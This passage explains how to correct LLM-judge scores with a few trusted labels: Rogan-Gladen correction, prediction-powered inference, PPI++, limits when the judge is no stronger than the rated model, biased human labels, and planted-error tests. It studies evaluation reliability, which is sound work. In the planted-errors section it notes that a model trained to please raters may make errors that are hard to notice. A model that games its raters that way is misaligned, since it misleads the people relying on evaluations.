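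### When the correction favours the worse model

A second chatbot gives good answers only 50% of the time, but it writes so smoothly that the judge passes half of its bad answers. It scores 45% + 25% = 70%, 4 points more than the better chatbot. If the developer corrects this score with the error rates he measured on the first chatbot, he gets (0.70 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6, or about 67%, and the worse chatbot now seems to lead by 7 points. Correcting both chatbots' raw scores with the same error rates divides the gap between them by *J*, even if bias produced the gap.

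With the second chatbot's own specificity of 0.5, *J* is 0.4 and the formula gives the correct 50%: (0.70 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ 0.4. But the lawyer has to label some of the second chatbot's answers too in order to measure that specificity.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. LLM judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it would lead to the right choice.

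Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates measured on Qwen put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49 points. Correcting each model's score with the error rates measured on that model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

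Mistral Large had passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so the shared correction treated many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong. Some of these rejections may not have been the judge's errors, because Fiedler counted an answer as correct if the final letter was right but instructed the judge to pass only accurate and sufficient reasoning. If Gemma often reached the right letter by bad reasoning, the judge was right to fail those answers, but the correction would still be inaccurate.

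Fiedler recommends calculating *J* for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a corrected comparison. In biology the warning was clear, because *J* was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. He calls these figures warning signals, not a test that a comparison can pass, and his engineering results support this caution. In engineering, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction turned Gemma's true lead of 1.2 points into one of 20.8. The judge's specificity was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen, while its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma. These differences partly cancel in *J*, but both inflate Gemma's corrected score. A developer should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, using the same labels.

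Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured on one set of cases also hold for others. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model judge to decide which of 65,704 pairs of review comments were similar, then corrected the totals with error rates from 164 labelled pairs. Some of the 65,704 pairs compared two human reviewers, but none of the labelled pairs did. The correction therefore assumes that the judge's error rates were the same for those comparisons, which the paper describes as plausible but untested.

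### Combining many ratings with a few trusted labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowing error rates from another model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure the judge's average error on a labelled sample and subtract it from the judge's average on everything else:

estimate = judge's average on unlabelled answers − (judge's average − trusted average on labelled answers).

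Suppose the judge passes 70% of the second chatbot's 10,000 answers. The lawyer checks a random 200 of these answers and finds that 100 are good, but the judge passed 140 of the 200. The judge's pass rate is 20 points too high on this sample, so the developer estimates that 70% − 20% = 50% of all the answers are good. The chatbot's smooth style raises the judge's pass rate in both the sample and the full set, so the subtraction removes its effect. The developer doesn't need to know that style was the cause, and he can use the same method for scores out of ten.

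But the corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the lawyer's labels alone. The judge wrongly passes 25% of the second chatbot's answers and wrongly fails 5%, so the variance of its errors is 0.30 − 0.20² = 0.26. The variance of the lawyer's labels is only 0.25, so the developer would do slightly better to ignore the judge and use the proportion of good answers among the 200 the lawyer labelled.

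A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) lets the labelled data determine how much weight the judge gets. The estimate becomes

trusted average + *λ* × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers).

If *λ* is 0, the developer ignores the judge, and if it is 1, he makes the full subtraction. The best value for the second chatbot is a little under 0.5. With the best value, the estimate is at least as precise on average as one from the labels alone, but a developer with few labels may choose *λ* badly.

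When judge ratings are plentiful, the share of labels that this method saves is about *r*², the square of the correlation between the judge's ratings and the trusted ones. The correlation is about 0.62 for the first chatbot and 0.44 for the second, so the method saves roughly 38% and 19% of the labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use a similar figure to choose between automatic measures of translation quality. They square the correlation between human and automatic score differences for each pair of translation systems. Even a measure that tends to disagree with people can save labels, because *λ* can be negative and squaring removes the correlation's sign.

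A judge can have no average bias after calibration and still be nearly useless. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) calibrated model judges against workers' ratings and reduced their average bias to at most 0.003, but the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in those ratings. Giving every item the same average score, without using a judge, removed the bias about as well.

### How many labels are enough?

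Suppose the lawyer labels 200 of the first chatbot's answers, of which 120 are good and 80 bad, and the developer has as many judge ratings as he likes. The standard formulas give these approximate 95% margins of error around the true rate of 60%:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±8.6 points |
| The 200 labels without the judge | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 points |

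The Rogan-Gladen correction does worst because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates, and does not use the 60% share of labelled answers that were good. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on votes from Chatbot Arena. The correction did not give a more precise result than the human labels alone for any of the seven, although it did for GPT-4.1-mini on an easier set of comparisons.

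The Rogan-Gladen formula ignores the share of good answers in the labelled sample, which is an advantage when that share differs from the share in the answers being judged. Suppose the developer reuses last month's labels, from when 60% of the answers were good and the judge's pass rate was 6 points too high. This month only 20% are good, and the judge passes 42%. Subtracting 6 points gives 36%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 20%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed that its own calibration method, which needs fewer labels than the Rogan-Gladen correction, is also biased when the shares differ. As the share of good answers in the labelled sample varied from 30% to 70%, the method's bias went from −0.14 to +0.14, while the bias of the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed close to zero.

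The developer can avoid choosing between these risks if the lawyer labels a fresh random sample of the answers to be rated, but the corrected rating may still be wrong by chance. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval excluded the true figure. Fiedler divided the questions at random only once, so an unrepresentative labelled sample may explain part of the error.

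Corrections based on very few labels can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), only three labels were available to estimate a judge's specificity for one catalogue of films, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which a judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. A correction based on the judge's pass rate cannot identify those 23, because the judge gave every item in the batch the same verdict.

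More labels solve only part of the problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled items for each of the two conditions it compared, and the interval for the corrected difference included zero. As the paper notes, labelling more items would narrow the interval but would not show that the judge made the same errors on the labelled items as on the rest.

### A judge no better than the model it rates

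Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is right no more often than the rated model gives good answers, *r*² is at most 0.5. No unbiased method can then save more than half the trusted labels, even with unlimited ratings from the judge. The proof assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, a judge that is right at least half the time, and labels chosen at random.

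For example, suppose a model gives 90 good answers in 100, and the judge correctly rates 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. The judge then fails 9 good answers and 9 bad ones, so half of the answers it fails are good. Here *r*² is about 0.39, so a developer who would have needed 1,000 labels without the judge still needs about 610 with it.

Dorner and colleagues calculated how many labels model judges could save on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the judges could save more than half the labels only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges have improved, but so have the models they rate, and a company testing its best model may have no better model to judge it.

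The limit is looser if the judge is more accurate at judging than the model is at answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three-quarters of the labels. Judging can be much easier than answering, as when a judge can run a program's tests instead of writing the program.

### When the trusted labels are judgements too

All these methods correct the judge towards the trusted labels, so any bias in the labels remains. Lee and colleagues say that they treat human evaluation as the truth. Suppose the lawyer approves every good answer but also 20% of the bad ones, because they sound authoritative. If 60% of the answers are good, she approves 68%. A perfect correction would give 68%, and more labels from her would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

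The labels may also depend on the judge they are supposed to check. In the study of recommenders, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have swayed the labellers and made the judge look more accurate than it was. The developer can prevent this by hiding the verdict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 reference sets of code, and a model calibrated against the experts labelled the other 39. All the models came from one family, so the judge and the labelling model may have made some of the same mistakes. The paper acknowledges both weaknesses.

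If raters differ in taste, the developer can still estimate what share of a particular group would approve. He could ask one randomly chosen driver about each answer in his labelled sample and use those verdicts in prediction-powered inference. A panel's majority verdict would not measure this share, because if 60% of drivers like each answer, a large panel will approve nearly all of them. *EuroExec* (2026) used experts to rate models' work on executive decisions, and warns that another group would have produced different numbers. Anyone reporting such ratings should therefore say who gave them.

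Majority votes can also mislead when each question has a right answer. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) points out that two systems can be ranked correctly when scored against one rater but in the wrong order when scored against the majority vote of three, although it describes the conditions for this as uncommon.

The problem is worse when the models are more accurate than the person whose labels the developer trusts. Suppose the lawyer answers 100 yes-or-no questions about appeals and gets 80 right. Model X gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the developer marks both against the lawyer's answers, X scores 95 and Y scores 85, because each model loses a point whenever it is right and the lawyer is wrong. Dorner and colleagues proved that the more accurate model always scores lower on yes-or-no questions when every model is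 right wherever the judge marking it is right. Their proof applies to human judges as well, so the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the lawyer's opinion.

### Waiting for the outcome

The developer could find out whether drivers who followed each chatbot's advice won their appeals. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* recommends using real outcomes instead of human ratings whenever they exist, as they do for forecasts. The developer would not need an outcome for every answer, since a few hundred could serve as the trusted labels in prediction-powered inference if those cases are a random sample.

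An outcome is good evidence only if it depends on the quality of the answer. Drivers with strong cases will often win despite bad advice, and if more of them use one chatbot, that chatbot will look better. The developer can prevent this by assigning drivers to chatbots at random, but he may need a lot of drivers. If better advice raises the success rate from 40% to 45%, he needs about 1,500 drivers per chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

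Outcomes can show that confident judgements are wrong, as METR's timings of software developers did, but they may come too late to be useful. The outcome of pension advice might not be known for thirty years, and no outcome will ever show whether the surgeon was wrong to kill his visitor.

### Planting errors

Another option is to make one detail of an answer wrong and see whether the raters notice. If the lawyer has confirmed the deadline in an answer, the developer can change that deadline and be sure the new version is worse. He doesn't need to know how good the rest of the answer is, so he can use this test even on work too advanced for the raters to assess as a whole.

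He can also use the result to estimate how many errors the raters missed. Suppose he plants 20 errors, and the raters find 18 of them along with 9 that were already there. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, they found 90% of the original errors, so there were about 10 (9 ÷ 0.9). But if they found only 20% of the original errors, there were about 45 (9 ÷ 0.2).

A developer who tests a judge by planting only wrong prices would not learn whether it misses other kinds of mistake. The judge in *Catching One in Five* detected only about a fifth of the patterns of error it should have found in conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. A model trained to please raters may also make errors that are unusually hard to notice, because raters penalised the obvious ones.

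The developer can make the test harder by planting copies of errors that experts have found in real answers. This gives better evidence about known kinds of error, but the developer still can't plant kinds that nobody has discovered.

### Checking one claim at a time

Raters who cannot judge an answer as a whole can often check parts of it. An answer about appealing a parking fine might include a deadline, an address, and a claim about whether paying the fine ends the right to appeal. The developer can have someone check each of these against the rules. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys AI judges, focusing on those that reach their verdicts through explicit checks like these.

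This works only if the checks are accurate and cover everything important. If an answer contains ten claims and each check is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten checks will be right for only about 60% of answers. An answer can also pass every check and still leave out the fact the driver most needed. To catch such omissions, the developer needs a list of what a good answer should contain, and writing that list takes judgement.

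The study of recommenders used a narrow check of this kind, in which a judge decided whether each title that a model recommended matched an entry in a catalogue. Even on this simple question, the judge made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled, so the overall rate was only 4 percentage points too low and was much more trustworthy than the verdict on any single title. Matching a catalogue entry also does not make a title a good recommendation.

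Someone also has to decide how much each claim matters. Ruth and the lawyer might agree that an answer gives the right deadline in an unkind tone, but disagree about whether it is better than a kind answer that gives no deadline. Checking the claims separately at least shows that they disagree about priorities, not facts.

### Extrapolating from tasks with known answers

Finally, the developer could measure a judge's errors on questions with known answers and assume that it makes similar errors on questions without them. This is extrapolative calibration, and the developer needs a reason to think that the judge works the same way on both kinds of question.

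Fiedler's results show how risky it can be to correct ratings with error rates from another subject, even within the same exam. Mistral Large passed about 20% of Qwen's wrong answers in engineering, 43% in mathematics, 60% in biology and 66% in law. Suppose Qwen gets 40% of a set of law questions right. At the error rates Fiedler measured in law, Mistral Large would pass about 73% of its answers. If the developer corrected this figure with the error rates from engineering, he would get 118% and would at least know that something was wrong. With the error rates from mathematics, he would get 58%, which looks reasonable but is 18 points too high.

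If he has answers in several subjects, he can test the assumption by leaving one out, predicting the judge's error rates there from its error rates in the others, and comparing the prediction with the actual rates. Good predictions across many different subjects would give him some reason to extrapolate further, especially if he knew why the judge makes its mistakes. But every subject in the test would have an answer key, and the judge may behave differently on questions that have none. If he can't predict its errors in law from its errors in mathematics, he has little reason to think he can use either to predict how well it judges whether a letter is kind.
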